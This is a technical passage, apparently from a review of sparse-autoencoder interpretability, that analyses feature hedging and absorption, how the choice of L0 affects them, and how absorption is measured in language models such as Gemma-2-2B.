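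The errors also look different to someone reading the latents. An absorbed "dog" latent fails to fire on labradors. A hedged one fires on every dog and nothing else, so its firing pattern looks correct even though its activation strengths and the direction it adds to the reconstruction are wrong.

### One latent, two features

Chanin and colleagues studied hedging in the smallest possible setting, an SAE with a single latent and data with two features. The features were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and had strength 1 when present. Feature 1 fired on 25% of inputs. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

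In the first experiment, feature 2 fired independently on 20% of inputs. The latent's encoder and decoder directions both contained only feature 1. But the decoder bias had learned feature 2's direction with a length of 0.2, even though the data had no constant offset.

This is the simplest form of the hedged bet. If the SAE adds an amount $b$ of feature 2 to every input, the expected squared error along that direction is

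$$0.2\,(1-b)^2 + 0.8\,b^2,$$

which is smallest at $b = 0.2$. The error falls from 0.20 to 0.16, even though the reconstruction is now slightly wrong on the 80% of inputs that don't contain feature 2. Chanin and colleagues suggest thinking of the decoder bias as a latent that is always on. Every other feature is then its child, so the bias hedges even when the features are independent of one another.

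In the hierarchical experiment, feature 2 fired on 20% of the inputs that contained feature 1 and never without it, so it was present in 5% of all inputs. Here the latent's encoder and decoder directions both mixed the two features, with about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. Raising the L1 penalty did not help.

Chanin and colleagues then let feature 2 also appear without feature 1. Its probability was 0.2 when feature 1 was present and 0.1 when feature 1 was absent, so the features were now positively correlated but not hierarchical. The latent again included some of feature 2 with an L1 coefficient of 0.001, but matched feature 1 alone with a coefficient of 0.1.

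Reversing the two probabilities made the features anti-correlated, and the latent took on a negative component of feature 2. The decoder bias can explain this. If the bias adds a little of feature 2 on every input, it adds too much when feature 1 is present, because feature 2 is rarer there. The latent can correct for this by subtracting some of feature 2. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove the negative component either.

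As a control, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with two latents on the positively correlated and the anti-correlated data. They kept the L1 coefficient of 0.001 that had led to hedging between positively correlated features. Both SAEs recovered both features perfectly, so correlation caused mixing only when the SAE was missing a latent.

The low penalty made this control easier to pass. By the previous section's formula for partial absorption, the degree of absorption in the positively correlated data should be about 0.0003 with a coefficient of 0.001, and about 0.03 with a coefficient of 0.1. A second latent removes the hedging, but a little absorption would probably appear with a stronger penalty. For hierarchical features, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption outright.

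Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of feature correlations in SynthSAEBench, a larger and messier setting than the toy experiments. The SAEs there have far fewer latents than there are features. Stronger correlation raised the share of variance the SAEs explained but slightly lowered their F1 scores at detecting individual features. Hedging would have both effects, since a latent that mixes correlated features can help reconstruct several at once but detects each less accurately. However, the data also contained superposition and hierarchies, so the result supports the toy experiments without isolating hedging as the cause.

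### Why squared error prefers a mixture

To find out which part of the loss was responsible, Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss of a single-latent SAE as its direction moved from the parent to the child. The paper shows only the curves, but a short calculation gives the exact position of the minimum.

Let the latent's encoder and decoder share one direction of length one, at an angle $\theta$ from the parent $f_1$ towards the child $f_2$:

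$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent is the parent, and at 45 degrees it is an equal mixture of the two. The SAE has no biases. As before, the parent appears alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$. On an input $x$ the latent fires at $l \cdot x$ and the SAE reconstructs $(l \cdot x)\, l$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$. For the two kinds of input that contain anything, this comes to

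$$\text{parent alone: } 1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta, \qquad \text{both: } 2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta.$$

The expected reconstruction loss is therefore

$$L(\theta) = p_{10} \sin^2\theta + p_{11}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

Its derivative is $p_{10}\sin 2\theta - 2p_{11}\cos 2\theta$, which is zero when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the child ever occurs, so the best latent is never the parent alone.

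One of the paper's two examples has $p_{10} = 0.3$ and $p_{11} = 0.1$. The best angle is then about 17 degrees:

| Input | Probability | Squared error if the latent is the parent | Squared error at 17 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Expected loss | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixture introduces a small error on the 30% of inputs where the correct latent would have made none. But it removes more than half of the error on the 10% where the child is present, so the expected loss falls by 30%.

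In the paper's other example, the child is usually present when the parent is, with $p_{10} = 0.1$ and $p_{11} = 0.3$. The best angle rises to about 40 degrees, close to an equal mixture, and the loss falls from 0.300 to 0.046. Labelling this latent as the parent would miss the child, which contributes almost as much to its direction.

These results agree with the plotted curves. The paper mixes the two features in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, then rescales the latent to length one, so the angles correspond to $\alpha \approx 0.23$ and $\alpha \approx 0.46$. In both plots, the loss has a single minimum between $\alpha = 0$ (the parent) and $\alpha = 0.5$ (the equal mixture). This minimum exists even when the L1 coefficient is zero, so it doesn't require a sparsity penalty.

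The formula also comes close to the trained SAE's result in the hierarchical experiment. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, it gives a best angle of about 13 degrees, at which the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. Chanin and colleagues found a ratio of about a quarter. Their SAE could learn two different directions and use biases, but apparently gained little from doing so.

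This also explains why hedging affects the encoder and decoder equally. For a fixed decoder direction, a single latent minimizes the squared error by firing in proportion to the input's component along that direction. The best encoder direction is therefore the decoder direction, including any other features mixed into it. In absorption, two latents add some of the parent's direction, so how strongly one should fire depends on what the other contributes, and each latent's encoder direction differs from its decoder direction.

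For small angles, mixing adds about $p_{10}\theta^2$ to the reconstruction error and removes about $2p_{11}\theta$ from it. Partial absorption involves the same kind of tradeoff, except that there mixing reduces the sparsity penalty instead of the reconstruction error.

The squaring itself matters too. Suppose the loss were the plain distance between the input and its reconstruction. For angles up to 45 degrees, its expected value would be

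$$p_{10}\sin\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

With $p_{10} = 0.3$ and $p_{11} = 0.1$, this is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where the latent is exactly the parent. Plain distance gives no extra weight to large errors, so reducing them no longer outweighs the many small errors that the mixture adds. But plain distance doesn't always keep the latent equal to the parent. In the paper's second example, where the child is usually present, it is lowest at 45 degrees, where the latent is an equal mixture of parent and child.

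### What a stronger sparsity penalty can remove

Among the toy experiments, a strong L1 penalty eliminated hedging only in the one with positively correlated features. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to how often the latent fires.

In that experiment, feature 2 appeared without feature 1 on 7.5% of inputs. A latent whose encoder direction includes some of feature 2 can also fire on those inputs, which would raise its firing rate from 25% to as much as 32.5%. Each extra activation adds to the L1 loss. If the penalty is strong and the correlation between the features is weak, this increase outweighs the reduction in reconstruction error from mixing in feature 2.

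A child never appears without its parent, so including the child in the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. The L1 penalty also depends on how strongly the latent fires, but this has almost no effect. As the latent turns towards the child, it fires a little less when the parent is alone and a little more when both are present. In the example with a best angle of 17 degrees, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 moves the minimum by about 0.2 degrees, towards more mixing. In the paper's plots, the penalty leaves the minimum where it was.

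When the features are anti-correlated, the encoder has a negative component of feature 2. This component makes the latent fire more weakly when both features are present and never makes it fire on additional inputs. The penalty slightly favours this kind of hedging.

A stronger penalty therefore helps only where the mixed-in feature often appears without the main one. It also worsens absorption between features that have their own latents.

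### Hedging as omitted-variable bias

Regression has a similar problem, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. If a regression predicts wages from years of schooling but leaves out ability, which raises wages and tends to go with more schooling, the coefficient on schooling will include part of the effect of ability. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician David Cox credited the formula for this bias to William Cochran's work of 1938, and a special case had already appeared in Fisher's work in 1925.

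Another textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), gives the bias as the product of two coefficients. One is the omitted variable's coefficient in the full regression. The other comes from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. The bias is zero if the omitted variable has no effect on the outcome or is uncorrelated with the included variable.

*Feature Hedging* doesn't make this comparison, but it fits the toy experiments well. The outcome is the activation $x$, and the explanatory variables are the strengths of the two features. The full regression is $x = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2$, so the directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ play the part of coefficients. Suppose the SAE's one latent fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. Choosing its decoder direction and decoder bias to minimize squared error is then a regression with feature 2 left out. The formula gives

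$$d = f_1 + \delta f_2, \qquad \delta = P(\text{feature 2} \mid \text{feature 1}) - P(\text{feature 2} \mid \text{no feature 1}),$$

and the decoder bias takes on feature 2 in the amount $P(\text{feature 2} \mid \text{no feature 1})$. These are the predictions beside what Chanin and colleagues found:

| Relation of feature 2 to feature 1 | Predicted amount in the latent | Predicted amount in the decoder bias | Result of training |
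|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.2 | None in the latent, 0.2 in the bias |
| Child | 0.2 | 0 | About a quarter as much as feature 1 in the latent |
| Positively correlated | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some in the latent with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Anti-correlated | −0.1 | 0.2 | A negative amount in the latent |

The formula also suggests how hedging would look in a language model, where a parent may have many children. If a parent had 100 mutually exclusive children, each present on 1% of the parent's occurrences and none with its own latent, the parent's latent would include about 0.01 of each child's direction. If these directions are at right angles, the hundred pieces add up to a vector a tenth as long as the parent's direction. No single child would stand out, which fits Chanin and colleagues' expectation that hedging in language models will look like noise mixed into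 each latent.

The comparison with regression is inexact because an SAE computes its own explanatory variable with the encoder. In a regression, that variable is fixed data, so leaving out ability distorts the coefficient on schooling but doesn't change anyone's recorded years of schooling. In an SAE, training adjusts the encoder to suit the distorted decoder. This distorts the latent's activations too, which in turn changes the mixture. This is why, in the hierarchical experiment, the calculation with a shared direction gave 0.24 rather than the 0.2 that the regression formula predicts.

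Ordinary regression has no sparsity penalty either. In the positively correlated experiment, the formula predicts that the decoder should include a tenth of feature 2 even if the latent fires only when feature 1 is present. But the paper reports no hedging when the penalty is strong. The penalty on extra firing can explain why the encoder leaves out feature 2, but not why the decoder does. Including it in the decoder would reduce the remaining reconstruction loss of 0.11 by only about 0.002, so training may not have found this improvement.

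The most important difference is that adding the missing variable to an SAE can replace one distortion with another. If ability is the only variable left out of an otherwise correct regression, including it removes the bias from the coefficient on schooling. When an SAE gains a latent for a missing child, it stops hedging over that child, but a sparsity penalty then favors absorbing the parent. A researcher also can't choose which variable to add, because training determines what a new latent will represent.

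Omitted-variable bias is a bias only with respect to a particular question. A regression without ability is still the best linear prediction of wages from schooling alone, and it misleads only someone who wants the effect of schooling. Similarly, a hedged latent is the best available one for reconstruction but misleads someone who wants the direction of a single feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that calling a merged latent an error therefore requires saying what it was supposed to recover. In the toy experiments the answer is clear, because the experimenters chose the features. But a language model may merge correlated concepts into one direction, and a latent that did the same would describe the model correctly. The SAE's reconstruction loss does not distinguish the two cases, so deciding between them takes separate evidence about how the model represents the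 concepts.

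## What the sparsity budget adds and which part of the objective is to blame

The standard account attributes absorption to the sparsity penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says it arises when hierarchical features interact under the sparsity objective. Hedging seems to have another cause, though it is commonly blamed on the penalty too, because a single latent mixes parent and child even when the penalty is zero. But sparsity can also lead to hedging by limiting how many latents fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with a latent for every feature still mixes correlated features if its L0 is below the true L0, the average number of features active on an input.

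### Enough latents, but too few active

Their smallest experiment had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. The SAEs had five latents and used BatchTopK, which allows a fractional L0.

With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on some of feature 0, but none of each other's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had started this second SAE at the correct dictionary, so training had moved it away from the right answer.

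When the correlations were negative, the four latents took on a negative amount of feature 0 instead. With zero correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features. Letting the features' directions overlap slightly made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern.

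A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions with random correlations. The most frequent feature fired on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the paper gives the true L0 as 11. (Evenly spaced frequencies between those two add up to about 9.9, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.) SAEs with 50 latents gave these results:

| L0 of the SAE | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
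| 5 | Every latent mixes correlated features, and those for frequent features are the worst |
| 11 | Every latent matches its feature |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others mix features |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same data. They expected these SAEs to do best at an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that are active at once. The latents were cleanest near that value, but they still contained some of the features that had no latent. So the right L0 depends on the width, and setting it correctly does not remove the hedging caused by having too few latents.

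### Why the reconstruction loss rewards mixing

To test whether the objective itself favoured the wrong dictionary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the trained SAE, which had an L0 of 5, with the ground-truth SAE restricted to the same L0. On 100,000 inputs, the mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE.

This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mixing because the ground-truth SAE has no decoder bias. A bias could supply the average of whatever the SAE leaves out. With about six of the eleven active features left out per input, it would lower the error to roughly 4.2, still far above 2.73.

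The paper's appendix explains the result with two theorems. The first concerns two orthogonal features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire on any input. The SAE has no biases, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Let $P_1$ be the probability that feature 1 appears alone and $P_{12}$ the probability that both features appear. The proof keeps latent 2 at feature 2 and turns latent 1 towards it. If both features have strength 1 and latent 1 turns by an angle $\theta$, the expected loss is

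$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

This is the formula from the previous section for an SAE with a single latent. Feature 2 now has its own latent, but that latent cannot fire when both features are present, so it contributes nothing to the reconstruction in those cases. In the paper's example, $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$ and feature 2 never appears alone. The correct dictionary has a loss of 0.4, while mixing the two features in latent 1, in proportions 0.6 and 0.4, lowers it to 0.154.

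But in this example feature 2 is a child of feature 1, and absorption achieves an even lower loss. If latent 1 stays at feature 1 and latent 2 points along the sum of the two features, one latent reconstructs each input perfectly, and the loss is zero. The proof excludes this solution because it holds latent 2 fixed, but its conclusion that the best dictionary mixes features is still correct. The example also shows that under a tight L0, both hedging and absorption can lower the same reconstruction loss, and that absorption lowers it more when the hierarchy is strict.

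The second theorem covers any number of orthogonal features, with one latent each and TopK. It starts from the correct dictionary and turns latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

$$l_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ doesn't make the top $k$. If the features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, the correct dictionary has an error of $m_j^2$ along these two directions. After the turn, the error is

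$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j.$$

On all other inputs the error rises by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ at most, which is negligible for small $\varepsilon$. The slope of the expected loss at the correct dictionary is therefore

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0.$$

The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. Gradient descent will move away from it if the SAE starts there, as happened in the five-feature experiment.

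The theorem applies more broadly than the paper's summary suggests. It requires only that some inputs have more than $k$ active features, even if the average is below $k$. Suppose each of two features appears alone on 30% of inputs and both appear on 10%. The average input then has 0.8 active features, and the SAE may use one latent. By the formula above, latent 1 should still turn by about 17 degrees, which lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.070. For a TopK SAE, an L0 equal to the true average is therefore too low whenever the number of active features varies. BatchTopK can use fewer latents on inputs with few features and more on inputs with many, which is presumably why it recovered the features at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately.

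The theorem also does not predict the negative mixing. The two features in this example are anti-correlated, since feature 2 is present on 25% of the inputs with feature 1 and 50% of those without it. Yet latent 1 gains from a *positive* amount of feature 2. According to a remark in the paper, anti-correlation reverses the direction, but this contradicts the proof, where $m_i m_j$ is always positive.

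The likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out. A BatchTopK SAE drops a feature when its activation falls below a cutoff shared by the whole batch, and the bias can supply the average amount dropped. Including feature $j$ in latent $i$ then helps only if the SAE drops $j$ more often than usual when latent $i$ fires. The SAE drops $j more often if the features are positively correlated and equally often if they are independent. It drops $j$ less often if they are anti-correlated, so the latent should subtract some of $j$. These predictions match all three experimental results. The omitted-variable formula also applies here, with "present but dropped" in place of "present".

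### Too high an L0, and changing it during training

An SAE with too high an L0 goes wrong for a different reason. Suppose two latents have the decoder directions $d_1 = f_1 - 0.5 f_2$ and $d_2 = f_2 - 0.5 f_1$. The SAE can reconstruct feature 1 exactly as $\tfrac{4}{3} d_1 + \tfrac{2}{3} d_2$, and feature 2 with the weights swapped. The error is zero even though neither latent matches a feature. This dictionary needs two latents for an input with one feature, while the correct dictionary needs only one. If the budget allows two, both dictionaries have the same reconstruction loss.

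This difference between the two errors shows up when L0 changes during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the 50-feature data and moved L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, while one that started at 2 kept many wrong latents. Lowering L0 rules out solutions that need extra latents, but raising it doesn't undo mixtures the SAE has already learned, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret as a local minimum. This is a reason to start high and lower L0 gradually when the right value is uncertain.

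Adjusting a penalty is a less direct way to reach the right L0, and how well it works depends on the SAE's design. The JumpReLU SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* stayed near an L0 of 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths. By contrast, Plascencia trained L1 SAEs on more crowded data, and in his settings with half of the feature pairs nested, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.0003 to 0.01 increased the share of active latents from 29% to 48%, though their activations got smaller. About 2.4% of the true features were active on an average input in those settings.

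### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and favoring the design with the lowest error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made such a plot for the 50-feature data and included the ground-truth SAE. Below the true L0, the trained SAEs had lower errors than the ground-truth SAE, even at settings where their latents barely resembled any feature. A plot like this would therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that found the correct dictionary.

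*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still evaluates a set of SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with curves of reconstruction fidelity at L0 values of 80 and 160. These curves show how much of an activation an SAE preserves, but they are a poor guide to whether its latents match features, particularly when nobody knows whether either value is below the true L0.

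Even at the right L0, good reconstruction is weak evidence of a good dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained at least about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. When all features were equally frequent, only three of the 3,200 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a decoder direction, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features in the same setting.

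These features fired independently, so neither hierarchy nor correlation can explain the failure. It is probably due in large part to packing 32 features into each dimension. A correct L0 is therefore not enough to recover features. TopK succeeded, so results for BatchTopK may not carry over to it.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, where the true L0 is 34, the ranking by reconstruction also differed from the ranking by latent quality. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the input on their own, matched the true features best but explained relatively little variance.

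### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

In a language model the true L0 is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore proposes a substitute that needs only the dictionary. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions should be more alike. The metric, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $h$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

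For example, if two unit-length latents are orthogonal except that each has a component of 0.3 along the same extra feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11 on the 50-feature data, and near an L0 of 7.6 on the SAEs with 25 latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. On Llama, the curve had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Both curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumped. The SAEs near the elbow also scored best on a set of more than 100 k-sparse probing tasks.

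On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most public SAEs with a listed L0 are below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low. This is plausible because the decoder metric agrees with the probing scores, but the evidence comes from a few layers of two small models.

They recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. A broad minimum doesn't identify a single best value, and the match with probing is weaker at high L0. The metric also requires training a series of SAEs. A procedure that adjusted L0 automatically during training worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

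The theoretical argument for the metric is also limited. The paper proves that, if all the true features are orthogonal, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises when at least two latents take on the same extra feature. If a latent mixes in a feature that no other latent contains, $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't change. Absorption also raises it, since a fully absorbed parent and child have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. A high value therefore indicates mixing but doesn't identify its cause.

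There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, and they suspect that the L0 was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks provides similar evidence. On synthetic data, the L0 that gave the best decoder directions was not the one at which the latents fired most accurately, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes.

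### Which part of the objective causes which distortion

| Distortion | Relation between the features | What is in short supply | What rewards the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption with an L1 or count penalty | A hierarchy, or nearly one | Nothing | The sparsity penalty |
| Absorption with TopK or BatchTopK | A hierarchy, or nearly one | Active latents | The reconstruction loss, given the limit |
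| Hedging in a narrow SAE | Any correlation | Latents | The reconstruction loss |
| Hedging at a low L0 | Any correlation | Active latents | The reconstruction loss, given the limit |

Absorption comes from sparsity pressure combined with a hierarchy among features, while hedging comes from squared error combined with a shortage of either latents or L0. Narrow SAEs hedge even without a sparsity penalty, so the penalty does not explain both distortions in them. At low L0, sparsity pressure is partly responsible for hedging, because a strong penalty or a small $k$ creates the shortage, and mixing features then reduces the squared error.

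It is less clear which shortage matters more in practice. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues found that a very low L0 increased hedging in language-model SAEs, but much less than a narrow width did. However, they measured hedging by adding new latents and checking what the old ones lost, which detects mixing with features that had no latent before. This method would largely miss mixing between features that each already have a latent, which is the kind that a low L0 produces.

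A shortage of latents may also be less harmful than the toy examples suggest. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that under certain conditions a dictionary with too few latents still recovers the most prevalent features. When they trained SAEs on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is compatible with hedging, because the theorem only requires a latent's direction to be close to the feature's. A latent that has turned 13 degrees towards a child, as in the earlier example, still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the parent.

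Their theorem also assumes that the dictionary may use as many latents per input as the true features ever require. This excludes the case where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing features lowers the loss. The two results are therefore compatible, and both imply that the choice of L0 is important.

### What removing the penalty would change

TopK SAEs have no penalty term but still limit the number of active latents. This avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes, which *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured at about 25% in SAEs with an L0 near 22.

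Absorption and hedging both persist without a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK produced clear absorption in the 12-feature experiment, and every mixture in *Sparse but Wrong* at an L0 of 1.8 or 5 arose without a penalty term. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports the same for language models, using results from SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs in seven designs. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in every design, including those with no penalty term, except Matryoshka SAEs.

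Removing the limit as well would end the reward for absorption, but nothing would then favour the faithful dictionary. Every degree of absorption in the earlier proof gives the same reconstruction, and so do dictionaries with directions like $f_1 - 0.5 f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.5 f_1$, which match no feature. A narrow SAE would still hedge over features that have no latent. It would also hedge between features that are positively correlated but often appear apart, which a strong L1 penalty had prevented.

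## Detecting absorption and hedging in language models

To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept that they can label themselves. The measurements described below all use the first letter of a word. That letter is never in doubt, and a concept such as "starts with S" has many children, since every word that starts with S implies it.

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts containing a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the activation at the new word's token. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations and ran the SAEs on the same activations.

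To find out whether the model's answer depends on a latent, they ablated it, which means setting its activation to zero and running the rest of the model again. They measured the effect on

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the logit (the model's raw score) for letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output. Inserting the SAE therefore changed nothing until they switched a latent off.

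### The case of "short"

The "starts with S" example from earlier sections comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt that listed several such words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired instead. The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the activation does contain the first-letter information.

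The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. That is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, so someone scanning the dictionary for spelling latents could easily miss latent 1085. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other words, so the two latents add similar amounts of the probe direction.

In the toy model, a fully absorbing latent had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its parent, because parent and child were equally strong. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, so the part of its direction perpendicular to the probe is about eight times as long as the part along it. Absorption in a real SAE can therefore be complete even when the parent makes up only a small part of the child's latent.

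A small cosine could also be an accident, which is why the ablations matter. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5. (A gap of 6 between two logits makes one letter about 400 times as probable as the other.) Chanin and colleagues then removed the probe direction from the latent before ablating it. If $d$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p$ is the probe direction, both of length one, this leaves

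$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p.$$

The change removed only about 1.4% of the squared length of $d$, but the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer for "short" therefore depended on the small part of latent 1085 that points along the probe, rather than on whatever else the latent represents about the word.

### The original absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measurement that they could repeat for every letter and SAE:

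1. Train a linear probe for the letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing. Start with the best single latent, and add another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
4. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating every active latent. A gradient-based approximation called integrated gradients makes this affordable.
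5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latents don't activate on 180 of them, and 120 of those pass the tests in step 5. The absorption rate is then 12%. The other 60 are also recall failures, but they don't count as absorption under this procedure.

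Step 2 keeps harmless splits from being counted as absorption. Without it, every capitalized word would look like a failure of the lower-case "l" latent. Step 2 also makes the rate depend on how much splitting the procedure recognizes, because each extra main latent leaves fewer tokens on which all the main latents are inactive. A latent for "starts with sh" might cover too few words to raise the F1 score by 0.03, and would then count as absorbing the feature even though its label is clear.

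Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they describe each as roughly the middle of a range that gives similar results:

| Threshold | Value used | Range said to work about as well |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in F1 that counts as a split | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead over the next largest ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

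The cosine threshold is so lenient that about one in nine random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would pass it. It is meant to rule out irrelevant latents before the ablations, which take more compute. Most of the detected absorbing latents had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15. The requirement for a dominant ablation effect is much stricter and makes false positives unlikely.

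This strictness probably makes the rate too low. The rate excludes partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly, and cases in which two or more latents share the parent's direction.

It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. At around layer 18, the model's attention heads copy the first letter from the word's token to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's token has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in later layers, but this method cannot detect it there.

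The absorption rate showed no obvious trend across layers 0 to 17. It was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. Both trends fit the theory. A wider SAE has more latents for individual words, each of which can absorb the parent's direction, and when fewer latents can be active, there is more to gain from saving one. The rate also differed greatly between letters, and the letters with the highest rates varied from one SAE to another.

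The same measurement also showed absorption in L1 SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption therefore isn't limited to Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design, but Chanin and colleagues trained too few of these SAEs to rank the designs.

### The SAEBench version

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggested three ways to relax the procedure: measure direction instead of ablating, allow several absorbing latents, and let the main latents fire weakly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adopted all three in their benchmark, *SAEBench*. They had inspected examples by hand and found that, in some SAEs, most cases of absorption were partial, shared among several latents, or both.

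The new version starts with the same probes and main latents. It then asks how much each active latent adds along the probe direction. If latent $i$ fires at $a_i$ and has decoder direction $d_i$, it adds $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$. The score for a token is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p},$$

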